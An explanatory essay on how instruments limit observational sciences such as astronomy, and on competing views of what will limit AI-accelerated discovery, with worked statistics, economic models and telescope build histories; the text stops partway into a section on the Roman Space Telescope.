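# Observational sciences limited by their instruments, and what that means for AI-driven discovery

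## What it means for a science to be limited by its instruments

Observational sciences study the world by recording what happens in it, with little or no power to arrange what happens. Astronomy is the oldest, and others include oceanography, seismology and satellite observation of the Earth. Crop research shares one of their difficulties, because a field trial has to wait for plants to grow. New knowledge in these fields depends on expensive equipment that takes years to put in place, such as telescopes, satellites, drifting floats and networks of seismometers. A science is *instrument-limited* when its next answers depend on measurements that no existing instrument has made.

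Whether a science is limited by its instruments matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI speeds up some parts of research far more than others. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) report that complex statistical analyses that once took months now take days. They also say that the main limit on discovery in astronomy is the ability to collect observations, and give as examples the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) and LIGO, a gravitational-wave detector. This is the judgement of an astronomer and two philosophers writing after a workshop, and they do not try to measure it. Whether they are right depends partly on what "limited" means and partly on statistics that apply to every instrument.

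### Finding cases and making them

A chemist who suspects that an impurity spoiled a reaction can rerun it without the impurity, but an astronomer who wonders whether a companion star triggered an explosion cannot remove the companion and watch again. Anderl (2015), in *Astronomy and Astrophysics in the Philosophy of Science*, explains this difference using the work of the philosopher Carol Cleland. An experimenter derives a test condition from a hypothesis, predicts what should happen under it, and then holds it fixed while varying other circumstances to rule out a misleading result. A scientist who studies the past starts with traces and has to work out what caused them. For the extinction of the dinosaurs, the traces included a layer of sediment rich in iridium and the Chicxulub crater in the Gulf of Mexico, which pointed to an asteroid. In astrophysics the traces are mostly photons. *Annotated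 bibliography* (2023), a guide to the philosophy of astrophysics, summarises Cleland's view that neither method is more objective or rational than the other.

Astronomers have a partial substitute for experiments, which Anderl calls the "cosmic laboratory". The sky contains many stars and gas clouds at different stages of development and in varied surroundings, so astronomers can often compare cases they could never produce. But the quality of these comparisons depends on the sample. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that a telescope detects only objects above its sensitivity threshold, and a field sensor records only the places where someone put it. A researcher who forgets this can mistake a gap in the data for a fact about nature.

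Searching harder finds more cases of some events but not of others. An astronomer who watches twice as many galaxies will record about twice as many supernovae a year, but a seismologist who wants to see one particular fault break has to wait. Crop researchers do run real experiments (King's textbook case of experimental design is a fertiliser test), but the growing season limits how quickly they get results. Whether a science is experimental or observational is therefore an imperfect guide to how fast it moves. The speed of discovery depends on how soon a researcher can get the next independent case.

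### The stages of a discovery

A discovery in an instrument-limited field goes through five stages. Researchers *propose* an explanation and a measurement that would test it. They *build* the instrument if none exists. Then they *observe*, *analyse* the data, and *interpret* the result, which usually leads to another proposal. The stages overlap in practice, and many projects rely on an instrument that somebody else built years ago.

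AI's most direct effect is to speed up analysis. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes groups of AI agents that search the literature, write and rewrite analysis code almost at once, and run numerical experiments as they go. Such systems also generate candidate theories in bulk, though it is less clear how much that helps. Ting (2025), in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, argues that astronomers have plenty of ideas, that proposing a new model of dark matter is easy, and that the bottleneck is verification. For Ting, verification requires simulations, statistical inference and a detailed understanding of observational biases, and much of that work happens on a computer. This bottleneck is therefore different from a shortage of instruments, and AI may ease a good part of it.

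It is harder to say where interpretation fits. In early 2026 Ting and colleagues wrote that experienced researchers often find AI weak at spotting which problems deserve attention, but findings like this go out of date quickly. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a more durable argument, that mathematicians have software that checks their work quickly, whereas physical verification in the natural sciences is slow and partial, and scientists then have to interpret its results.

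Observing and building are the stages that involve physical work. AI already helps with observing. Ting describes a system that learned to schedule real observations at a station of the Xinjiang Astronomical Observatory, and related methods for correcting atmospheric blur and steadying LIGO's mirrors. These get more out of each hour at the instrument, but they cannot increase the light that arrives from a faint star. Building still requires someone to cast the mirror and launch the satellite. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) makes the general point that moving from analyzing evidence to producing it takes physical work as well as scientific reasoning.

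Some gaps in knowledge have causes other than instruments. Ting sorts the gaps in astronomy into four kinds: too few objects in the sample, incomplete theory, information not yet extracted from complicated data, and simulations that fall short of reality. Only the first calls for new observations, and Ting considers it largely independent of deep learning. Cantalloube and Noûs (2026), in *Limits to Research in Astrophysics*, give an example of the reverse problem, in which JWST's spectrographs record the atmospheres of planets around other stars in finer detail than existing physical models can explain.

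### Three meanings of "cap"

People who say that instruments limit discovery may mean that instruments delay it, limit how fast questions can be answered, or permanently limit what anyone can know, and these claims differ a good deal in strength.

A delay postpones the answer without making it less complete. Suppose a telescope takes twelve years to build and two more to gather the necessary data, and astronomers then spend two years on the analysis. If AI cuts the analysis to a week, the answer arrives after about fourteen years instead of sixteen. Economists apply the same arithmetic to how slow tasks limit economic growth.

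Even a working instrument can make only so many measurements in a given time. Ben-Ami and Ofek (2026), in *Single object observations*, rate telescopes by "survey speed", the number of sources of a given brightness that a telescope can measure to a given quality per unit of time. They mention a spectrograph on the Keck I telescope in Hawaii, first described in 1995, which astronomers still use for more than 100 nights in an average year. Faster analysis does not increase the number of nights available for observing. A whole field is limited by its *measurement capacity*, the amount of independent information about the world that its instruments can gather in a year. More instruments raise this capacity, and so does software that makes an existing instrument more sensitive.

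Permanent limits are rarer. Cantalloube and Noûs name two: some astronomical events take longer than humanity is likely to last, and the finite speed of light puts most of the universe out of view. Because cosmologists have only one universe to study, they also face a statistical uncertainty that no telescope can remove.

A temporary limit can look permanent for a long time. Anderl recounts the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1989 argument that if space were full of undetectable microlenses (compact objects whose gravity bends passing light), astronomers could never separate the distortion from real features of the source. Theorists have since shown that a microlens makes the source behind it brighten and fade in a recognisable way, and observers can now tell whether one is present. The obstacle was real in 1989, but better theory and better equipment overcame it.

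### Why precision is expensive

Suppose a researcher takes N independent measurements of one quantity, each with a random error of typical size σ. When she averages them the errors partly cancel. The squared errors add up, so the sum of N measurements has a typical error of σ√N, and dividing by N leaves

error of the average = σ / √N.

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many measurements. An extra decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

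This applies only if the measurements are independent. If they all share a bias b, for instance from a badly calibrated sensor, the expected squared error of their average is b² + σ²/N, and increasing N does not reduce the first term. King concludes that agreement between instruments that fail in different ways is stronger evidence than repeated agreement from a single instrument.

The square-root rule also governs telescopes. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, and a count of n photons fluctuates by about √n. Astronomers judge a measurement by its signal-to-noise ratio (S/N), the strength of the wanted signal divided by the typical size of the random disturbance. Take a mirror of diameter D, an exposure time t, and a star that delivers f photons per unit of area and time. The telescope collects photons from the star in proportion to f × D² × t. It also collects photons from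 the glow of the night sky, in proportion to b × D² × t, where b now stands for the sky's brightness within the star's blurred image. When the sky far outshines the star, nearly all the noise comes from the sky, and

S/N ∝ (f × D² × t) / √(b × D² × t) = f × D × √t / √b.

If the star is ten times fainter, D × √t has to grow tenfold to make up for it. The same mirror would need 100 times the exposure, so one hour becomes 100 hours, or more than twelve eight-hour nights. Keeping the exposure the same would require ten times the diameter, so an 8-metre mirror becomes an 80-metre one.

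These numbers apply to a ground-based telescope whose sharpness is limited by the atmosphere, so a star's image covers the same patch of sky whatever the size of the mirror. Telescopes in space avoid this blur, and adaptive optics (mirrors that change shape rapidly to cancel it) can remove much of it on the ground. Such telescopes can reach the *diffraction limit*, where a wider mirror produces a smaller image. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (2025) explains that a wider mirror then both collects more photons and lets less background into each image. Bright stars are easier still, because their own photons supply most of the noise. For a ground-based telescope under a dark sky, Ben-Ami and Ofek put the point where background noise overtakes the star's own noise at magnitudes 19 to 22 (larger magnitudes mean fainter objects).

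| Main source of noise | S/N grows with | Exposure for a source ten times fainter | Or diameter, at the same exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source's own photons | √f × D × √t | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| Sky glow, atmospheric blur | f × D × √t | 100 times | 10 times |
| Sky glow, diffraction limit | f × D² × √t | 100 times | 3.2 times |

At the diffraction limit, the exposure needed for a given source falls with the fourth power of the telescope's diameter. *100 Times Faster and 3 Times Sharper*, which argues for an 8-metre space telescope, estimates on this basis that the Hubble Space Telescope's programmes on faint stars would run 100 times faster on the larger telescope.

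Cost makes the problem worse, because a telescope's price rises faster than its collecting area. Ben-Ami and Ofek use a formula from a survey of telescopes with mirrors of 1 to 12 metres, in which price rises as collecting area to the power 1.3. A telescope with ten times the diameter has 100 times the area and would cost about 400 times as much, if the formula holds that far. A hundred copies of the original telescope would collect the same light for 100 times the price. They therefore find that arrays of small telescopes are generally cheaper for observing single targets under atmospheric blur. They find that a large diffraction-limited telescope outperforms such an array only for targets fainter than about magnitude 20 to 24, though they warn that these thresholds depend on their assumptions.

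Better detectors can do little to help astronomers see fainter objects. According to *Comparison of optical observational capabilities for the coming decades* (2009), the combined efficiency of telescopes and detectors was already close to its maximum. Astronomers instead need larger mirrors, longer exposures, sharper images or darker skies.

### What processing can and cannot add

With measurements at such a price, it is natural to try to get more out of the ones already in the archive. Information theory sets a bound on this, the *data-processing inequality*: no processing of the data adds information about the unknown to the data. In symbols, let X be the unknown, Y the data, and Z anything that a researcher computes from Y alone. Then

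I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The bound applies to a neural network exactly as it does to a pocket calculator.

Ting applies the same reasoning to networks that turn noisy spectra into clean ones. An astronomer who fits a model to a cleaned spectrum will get tighter constraints on the star, but the extra precision comes from the network's training spectra. If the star's type was missing from the training set, the cleaned spectrum may show features of a type that was included, and the astronomer will have no easy way to notice.

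The bound applies only to what can be learned "from Y alone". If an analyst adds prior knowledge, a better physical model or other datasets, the bound then applies to all the inputs together. Better molecular data, for example, would let astronomers learn more from JWST spectra they already have. A network's training set is also outside knowledge, and it is legitimate to use. But Ting objects that the assumptions a network takes from its training set are hard to trace or quantify, so a user cannot easily tell how much of the answer came from the observations.

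The inequality concerns the information that data contain, but finding that information may take more computing power than anyone has. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of a strong pseudorandom number generator. Its output comes from a simple rule and a short secret key, but it looks like noise to anyone with realistic computing power and no key. They propose a measure, epiplexity, of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from a dataset, and they show that computation can increase it. They are interested in training data for AI models, and they caution that a high value does not guarantee usefulness for any particular task, so the measure can't be used to determine how much is left to find in an astronomical archive. It does help explain why Ting and colleagues can point to new discoveries in decades-old Hubble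 data, which contained information that earlier methods had missed.

By the square-root rule, a method that shrinks random error by a factor of k helps roughly as much as collecting k² times as much data. If the standard method leaves errors 40% above the smallest that the data allow, switching to a method that reaches that minimum is equivalent to about doubling the observing time. That is a large gain for a telescope that took decades to build, and it costs almost nothing, but astronomers can make it only once. After that, more precision has to come from new photons or from knowledge outside the data.

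## Three views of what will limit AI-driven discovery

Writers on AI and scientific progress disagree about what will limit discovery once analysis becomes easy. Some expect the limit to be measurement, because scientists will still need data to choose between theories. Others think existing data contain far more than anyone has extracted, so a much better analyst could discover a lot without new instruments. Still others expect AI to speed up the building of instruments too. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification, and one of the clearest lists of physical limits comes from someone who expects AI to get around many of them.

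### Measurement sets the pace

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists what would still limit a very capable AI system. Amodei imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. Intelligence may be like the pilots, in that the extra progress from adding a little more of it (its marginal return) depends on what else is available.

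Amodei names five things that could limit AI-driven discovery. Work in the physical world takes time because cells have to grow, hardware has to be made, and scientists often have to run experiments one after another, each building on the last. Data may be scarce. Some systems are too complex to predict, above all chaotic ones, in which small errors grow quickly. Laws, institutions and habits slow people down, sometimes for good reason. Physical limits, such as the speed of light, cannot be changed.

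Amodei's example of scarce data is particle physics. Physicists have invented many theories, but accelerators have produced too little data to choose among them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by speeding up construction of a bigger accelerator.

How much would such a shortage slow things down? Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, answers with Amdahl's law, a rule that computer designers use to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole machine. If AI can speed up a fraction f of the work by a factor S, then

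overall speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/S).

Suppose a ten-year project spends six years observing and four on everything else. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 years, a speedup of 1.56. If everything else takes no time, the project still takes six years, which is a speedup of 1.67 and less than five months shorter than with the tenfold improvement.

The possible speedup depends entirely on how much of the work AI can accelerate. Duraisamy guesses that thinking and routine labour make up about 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, which would allow a tenfold speedup. For commercial aviation he guesses 30%, which would allow a speedup of about 1.4 times. He counts telescopes and samples from the ocean floor among the physical bottlenecks, which he expects AI to ease least. These percentages are one researcher's impressions, and he warns that the proportions could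 change once AI passes some threshold.

Amdahl's law may even overstate how much faster analysis would help a busy telescope. The law describes one project whose stages happen in order. But a large telescope observes for some astronomers every clear night while others are still analysing what it recorded last year. If observing never has to wait for analysis, faster analysis produces each result sooner but doesn't increase the number of results per year. The main exception is when a quick first analysis helps astronomers choose the next target. Amodei mentions this benefit in a footnote, suggesting that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments and so narrow down the second.

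### The weak-link model

Amdahl's law treats every stage as fixed, but researchers can adjust, for example by analysing a small dataset more carefully when they can't get a larger one. Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, or how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless without right ones. At an elasticity of one or more, a large enough supply of one input can compensate for any shortage of the other.

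Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of the economy in which the elasticity between tasks is below one. Every task is then a *weak link*: even infinite output of some tasks leads only to finite production, because the remaining tasks hold the total back. A simple version with two inputs shows how this works. Let A be the amount of analysis, M the amount of measurement and ε the elasticity, give the two inputs equal weight, and start with A = M = 1. Output is

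Y = [½ A^((ε−1)/ε) + ½ M^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1)).

When ε is below one, the exponent on A is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as A grows. With unlimited analysis, output settles at

Y = 2^(ε/(1−ε)) × M.

The table shows output for three values of the elasticity ε, with measurement held constant. These values are illustrative, not estimates for any science.

| Elasticity | Twice the analysis | Ten times the analysis | Unlimited analysis |
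|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 2.55 | 8 |

At an elasticity of 0.2, doubling analysis brings most of the gain that analysis can ever bring. At 0.75, the eventual gain is large but comes slowly, and a tenfold increase in analysis gets less than a third of the way to an output of 8. The row for 0.5 matches Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time measuring. In every row, once analysis is unlimited, output rises in direct proportion to M, the number of useful measurements.

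Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so at an elasticity of 0.5 infinitely productive software would make the economy only about 2% larger. If AI did all the cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, the gain would be 50%. They also simulate growth over time, with AI helping to produce both ideas and goods. In the January 2026 version of the paper, automation speeds up growth, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would be under steady growth, and 19% higher by 2060.

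Jones and Tonetti's evidence for weak links comes from history. In their main estimate, essentially all the growth in US private-business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Under their least favourable assumptions, the loss is still at least 45%. Giving machines new tasks apparently raised productivity much more than improving their performance on existing ones.

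These numbers are provisional. Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast firms automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, which they call the weakest part of their work. Between January and March 2026, they also lowered one of their central estimates, of how much faster machines have improved than workers at individual tasks, from at least 5 percentage points a year to at least 3. They did not estimate how well analysis substitutes for measurement in any science, and the table shows how much the results depend on that.

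### Whether the weak links stay the same

Critics of the weak-link model mostly object to its fixed list of essential tasks. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces the gap between the two camps largely to how seriously each takes such bottlenecks. The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but disputes its timetable, arguing that a low elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour and that general-purpose robots will bring this about around the end of this decade. Bayesian Investor expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and says the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider reaches 13%.

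Jones and Tonetti anticipate part of this objection. Their list of tasks is fixed, but the ways of doing a task can change. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In the history they use as evidence for weak links, people also removed those links. Their model rules out a new method that makes a task unnecessary.

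Such methods do turn up in science. Amodei hopes that researchers will learn from cells in a dish what they now learn only from live animals. He also observes that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge trials to detect the benefit. A drug with twice the effect needs a trial only a quarter as large, by the square-root rule. Astronomers have less room to reduce how much they must measure, because they can look for an easier target but can't make a faint galaxy brighter.

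Bayesian Investor's argument applies to telescopes if labour makes them scarce, because robots could replace much of that labour, but it does not apply to the hours of starlight that an exposure needs. Bayesian Investor also expects physical constraints such as energy to remain weak links after 2030. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links, so the large gains come late even if the bottlenecks are removed one by one.

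### Existing data hold more than anyone has extracted

The weak-link model assumes that analysis is a poor substitute for measurement. The best-known challenge to that assumption is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people like Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to flicker, one star per second, each becoming brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The flickers encode a picture of 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, which takes a month and a half to arrive. The next picture comes ten years later.

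Humanity spends the decade studying the first picture. Researchers find that it is a grid of 32-bit cells with 512 columns and 256 rows, and they narrow the explanations to two main theories. The picture is either a projection of objects in five-dimensional space or the state of a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules. To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and ask them to predict the other 224. After a few more pictures, humanity knows a good deal about the physics of the senders' world.

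Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple on a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Yudkowsky accepts that data contain a limited amount of information. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so 20 bits can pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones. But a webcam delivers millions of bits, and the basic laws of physics are short enough to write on a page. He uses Solomonoff induction as his standard of comparison. This idealised method, which would take infinite computing power, considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives more weight to simple ones, and updates the weights as data arrive. He argues that the limit is so far above human performance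 that we can infer little from its existence about what a much better reasoner could do.

The history of science offers him some support. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory decades before Einstein explained why in 1915. The evidence was already available, and a faster thinker might have found the explanation much sooner. Amodei gives the gene-editing tool CRISPR as another example of a late discovery. Biologists first reported the repeated DNA sequences behind it in the 1980s, but it took about 25 years for anyone to realise that they could lead to a general way of editing genes. For most of that time, however, biologists also lacked experimental evidence of what the sequences did. They first showed by experiment in 2007 that the sequences belong to a bacterial immune system.

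### How many theories fit a few frames

The most detailed reply is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Titotal accepts that an ideal reasoner could learn a great deal from the first few frames. Two frames of a slightly rotating apple are enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions, and a third shows that motion can speed up. But the gains shrink quickly, because each new frame mostly repeats what the earlier ones showed. An image can have many pixels and still contain almost no information, as when a 400-megapixel camera takes a picture with its lens cap on.

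The frames also fit too many theories. An apple might fall with constant acceleration because distant masses attract it, because it is inside an accelerating spaceship, because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or because objects accelerate when nothing stops them. The first explanation is correct, but it looks implausible from the frames alone, since it requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in view. Two apples falling side by side also do not visibly move towards each other, which seems to count against the idea that masses attract.

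Two apples do attract each other, but far too weakly to see. titotal puts the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart at about 2 trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, roughly ten billion times as much. Averaging over a vast number of videos would not solve the problem, because neighbouring apples also change the airflow around each other in a consistent way, which creates a shared bias that more data do not remove.

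Physicists built equipment to tell these explanations apart. In the eighteenth century Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses with a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate torsion balance, inside an enclosure that kept out draughts. The evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory came from a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and from photographs of starlight bending by 1.75 arcseconds as it passed the Sun during an eclipse. A webcam pointed at an apple would have recorded neither effect. At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that its pictures of the apple and the grass were computer graphics, and that the code that produced them included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

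titotal and Yudkowsky partly talk past each other. titotal attacks the claim that the reasoner would think general relativity fairly likely, whereas Yudkowsky wrote only that the reasoner would have it as a hypothesis. The two claims are very different, and Bayes' rule for comparing theories shows why:

odds after the data = odds before × (probability of the data under theory 1 / probability of the data under theory 2).

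An AI can propose more theories and work out what each one predicts. But if two theories predict the same pixels, their likelihood ratio is 1, and observing those pixels doesn't change the odds between them.

Suppose a reasoner starts with odds of a million to one against a complicated theory that is true. The theory's prediction differs from a simpler theory's by d, and each independent measurement has a random error of typical size σ. Bringing the odds to even then takes about 28 × (σ/d)² measurements, which is 2,800 if d is a tenth of σ and 28 trillion if d is a millionth of σ. An instrument with a tenth of the error cuts the number a hundredfold. Better reasoning cannot reduce it if the reasoner already uses each measurement perfectly.

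Yudkowsky's story follows the same pattern. After ten years of work by a planet of geniuses, two theories remain, and the researchers need the second picture to decide between them. Within its first 128 bits, they see that it fits the five-dimensional theory and contradicts the leading cellular-automaton theories. The third picture, another decade later, forces a major revision of their physics. Better thinking let them develop theories in advance and learn as much as possible from each picture, but it could not make the next picture arrive sooner.

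This leaves open how much remains to be found in real archives. A webcam and an apple are an extreme case, as titotal admits, and an AI doing science today would start with centuries of measurements from purpose-built instruments. titotal also agrees that an AI with the same experimental results could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did. An archive can help confirm a theory as well as suggest one, if some past measurements happen to distinguish it from its rivals, as the records of Mercury's orbit did.

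### AI will build the instruments faster

A reader could accept everything titotal wrote and still expect rapid progress, reasoning that a superintelligence without the right instrument would try to get one. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse develop this idea most fully in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, through what they call a *technology explosion*.

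Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort AI could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year, from a much lower base. Once the two are level, total effort would grow at closer to the AI rate. More effort does not bring proportionally more progress, because the easy discoveries go first and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow roughly a thousandfold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold.

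They then consider the objection that research also needs experiments and equipment. To allow for this, they raise the threshold for research effort from a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold, which is still far below ten-million-fold.

That fixed allowance for physical work makes sense only if intelligence can substitute for physical work or produce more of it, which is the point in dispute. If analysis and measurement can't easily replace each other, no amount of extra analysis makes up for a shortage of measurement. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, increasing analysis ten-million-fold while measurement stays the same gives slightly less than twice the output, and another factor of ten adds almost nothing.

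MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to expect that AI would help scientists learn more from each experiment and run more of them. With cheap intellectual labour, scientists could spend the equivalent of millions of years of research on designing the most informative experiment and analysing its results. AI systems could also reanalyse existing data, and simulations could replace some experiments in fields such as materials science. Investors would have strong reasons to pay for more equipment. People whose desk work AI had taken over could run experiments, and robots could later replace them.

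MacAskill and Moorhouse make the larger claim that production itself would accelerate. They describe an *industrial explosion*, in which AI-controlled robots mine materials, make parts and assemble more robots and factories. Human labour would no longer limit the process, so industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. They cite solar panels as a precedent for falling costs, since the price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. They compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, and they expect a gradual start because people would have to help build the first capable ones.

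If this happened, it would change the observational sciences a great deal. If the output of instrument factories doubled every year for ten years, and all of the growth went into more instruments of the same design, annual production would be about 1,000 times larger. But a thousand times as many independent measurements would reduce random error only by a factor of about 32. An industrial explosion would therefore help most in sciences that need wide coverage, such as those that use sensors spread across an ocean. For questions that need much greater precision, a new kind of instrument might help more than a thousand copies of an old one.

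MacAskill and Moorhouse also partly agree with the measurement view. They expect slower progress where experiments are expensive or slow, such as in high-energy physics and drug development. Their forecast of a century of progress in a decade is an average over all fields. They say it could happen even if high-energy physics made no progress, as long as mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. By the same reasoning, their forecast could be right even if astronomy made almost no progress.

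### Getting around the limits

Amodei reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He expects other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he thinks these limits often loosen over time as intelligence is increasingly used to get around them. It could help to develop a new experimental method, build a larger accelerator or improve the rules for clinical trials. He thinks the limits may never disappear entirely, and that those set by the laws of physics will not change.

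Amodei's evidence comes from biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or intervening in living things, accounts for more than half of progress. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, for several reasons. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have been made years earlier. They often began as small projects that few people thought promising, and most do not depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time. From this he forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

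The argument fits some observational sciences better than others. A cheap new sensor or a better way of correcting a telescope's image resembles Amodei's examples, since it takes ingenuity and a modest budget. A large space telescope, by contrast, requires an enormous budget and years of construction, and is rarely held up for lack of an idea, so by Amodei's own tests the returns to intelligence should be lower there. Amodei heads a company that sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, although his essay sets out the limits more fully than most.

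Several readers who discussed Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong thought he was too cautious. One asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks he lists, when AI would apply many times more intellectual labour to them than civilisation has ever devoted to any topic. Another argued that humanlike robots alone could make physical experiments at least ten times faster than working through people, and that molecular-scale machines would speed them up even more if they proved possible.

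This argument is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that today's building times are fixed. It is a weaker reason to expect that any particular bottleneck can be removed, because failing to rule out a way around a bottleneck doesn't show that one exists. Some limits in observational science certainly can't be avoided, since no amount of thought makes light arrive sooner.

Even without shortages, discovery is limited because some steps have to happen one after another. Amodei thinks that AI might deliver even 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but is very sceptical of 100 years in one, because experiments and hardware take time and researchers have to repeat the cycle a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce. Suppose astronomers need three generations of an instrument, each designed using what they learned from the last, and each takes at least three years to build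 and use. More factories could produce more instruments, but astronomers would still wait at least nine years for the third generation's results.

Data limits are much easier to overcome when experiments run on computers, as they do in AI research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of training data will slow AI's improvement of AI but won't stop it from accelerating. One reason is that AI could invent learning methods that need no more examples than a person does. Another is that AI companies can test new methods in the setting where they will use them. Astronomers can't experiment on the early universe. Learning methods that need fewer examples would help them find patterns in small datasets, but would not reduce the number of photons needed to tell two nearly identical predictions apart.

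### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how fast measurement capacity can grow. When analysis is plentiful and measurement is the limit, a field's output rises in proportion to the amount of measurement, so the two sides can use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions. Capacity grows by about 40% in a decade if it doubles every 20 years, and by a factor of 32 if it doubles every two years. Whether the faster rate is possible depends on what makes instruments slow and expensive now. AI and robots might remove obstacles such as design work and the need for skilled labour, but not the long flight to the outer planets.

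The views also differ on how much unused information existing data contain, and no single answer is likely to hold for all of science. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for archives with thousands of objects that nobody has examined, and titotal's is strongest for archives where analysts have already measured the one quantity of interest almost as well as the noise allows. A practical test is to apply new methods to old data and see whether later measurements confirm the results, and whether the gains continue after the first round.

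Nobody in this debate denies that some limits are permanent, but people often mistake temporary limits for permanent ones. titotal calls the need for suitable observations a limitation that no intelligence can overcome. That is true of a reasoner with only a webcam, but Cavendish got the observations he needed by building a balance. The speed of light and the number of cases that nature supplies, by contrast, are permanent limits.

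## Why large observatories take decades to build

How fast astronomers can add measurement capacity depends partly on a new instrument's *lead time*, the years from its first proposal to its first scientific data. For the largest telescopes, the lead time is usually decades. In 1946, the astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer argued for putting a telescope in orbit, according to *10 fascinating facts about the Hubble Space Telescope*. The Hubble Space Telescope launched 44 years later.

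Part of that wait was unavoidable, since nobody had launched a satellite in 1946. Money and accidents account for much of the rest. NASA approved feasibility studies in 1971, but an estimated price of $400 million to $500 million made the telescope hard to win support for, and in 1975 a House subcommittee refused to fund it. Congress approved it in 1977 for a launch in 1983. According to CBS News' *STS-125 Mission Preview*, problems with the telescope and the space shuttle that would carry it delayed the launch to the autumn of 1986. In January of that year the shuttle Challenger exploded, and NASA grounded the fleet for nearly three years. Hubble, by then a $1.5 billion telescope, was launched in April 1990, according to *What it took to get the Hubble Space Telescope off the ground* (2015). Within weeks astronomers discovered that its main mirror had the wrong shape, and astronauts fitted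 corrective optics in 1993.

The table compares Hubble with three later space telescopes. Costs are not adjusted for inflation, and the early estimates do not all cover the same things.

| Telescope | Early proposal | Commitment to build | Early launch target | Launch | Early cost estimate | Later cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble | 1946 | 1977 | 1983 | April 1990 | $0.4–0.5 billion | About $1.5 billion |
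| James Webb | 1997 | 2009 | 2007 | December 2021 | $0.5 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Roman | 2010 | 2020 | 2024–2026 | August 2026 | $3.2–3.8 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Habitable Worlds | 2020 decadal survey | None yet | Early 2040s | – | $11 billion | – |

Ground-based telescopes can take as long to build. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile released its first images in June 2025 and began a ten-year survey of the southern sky on 30 June 2026. In the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026), the observatory's director spoke of more than two decades of work. The European Southern Observatory approved construction of its Extremely Large Telescope, also in Chile, in 2014 and is still building it. Work on the Square Kilometre Array, a pair of radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa, began in 2021.

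### Roman, from ranking to launch

The Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope took 16 years even though few things went badly wrong, which makes it a useful project to follow stage by stage. Its mirror is the size of Hubble's, and its camera covers about 100 times as much sky in each image.

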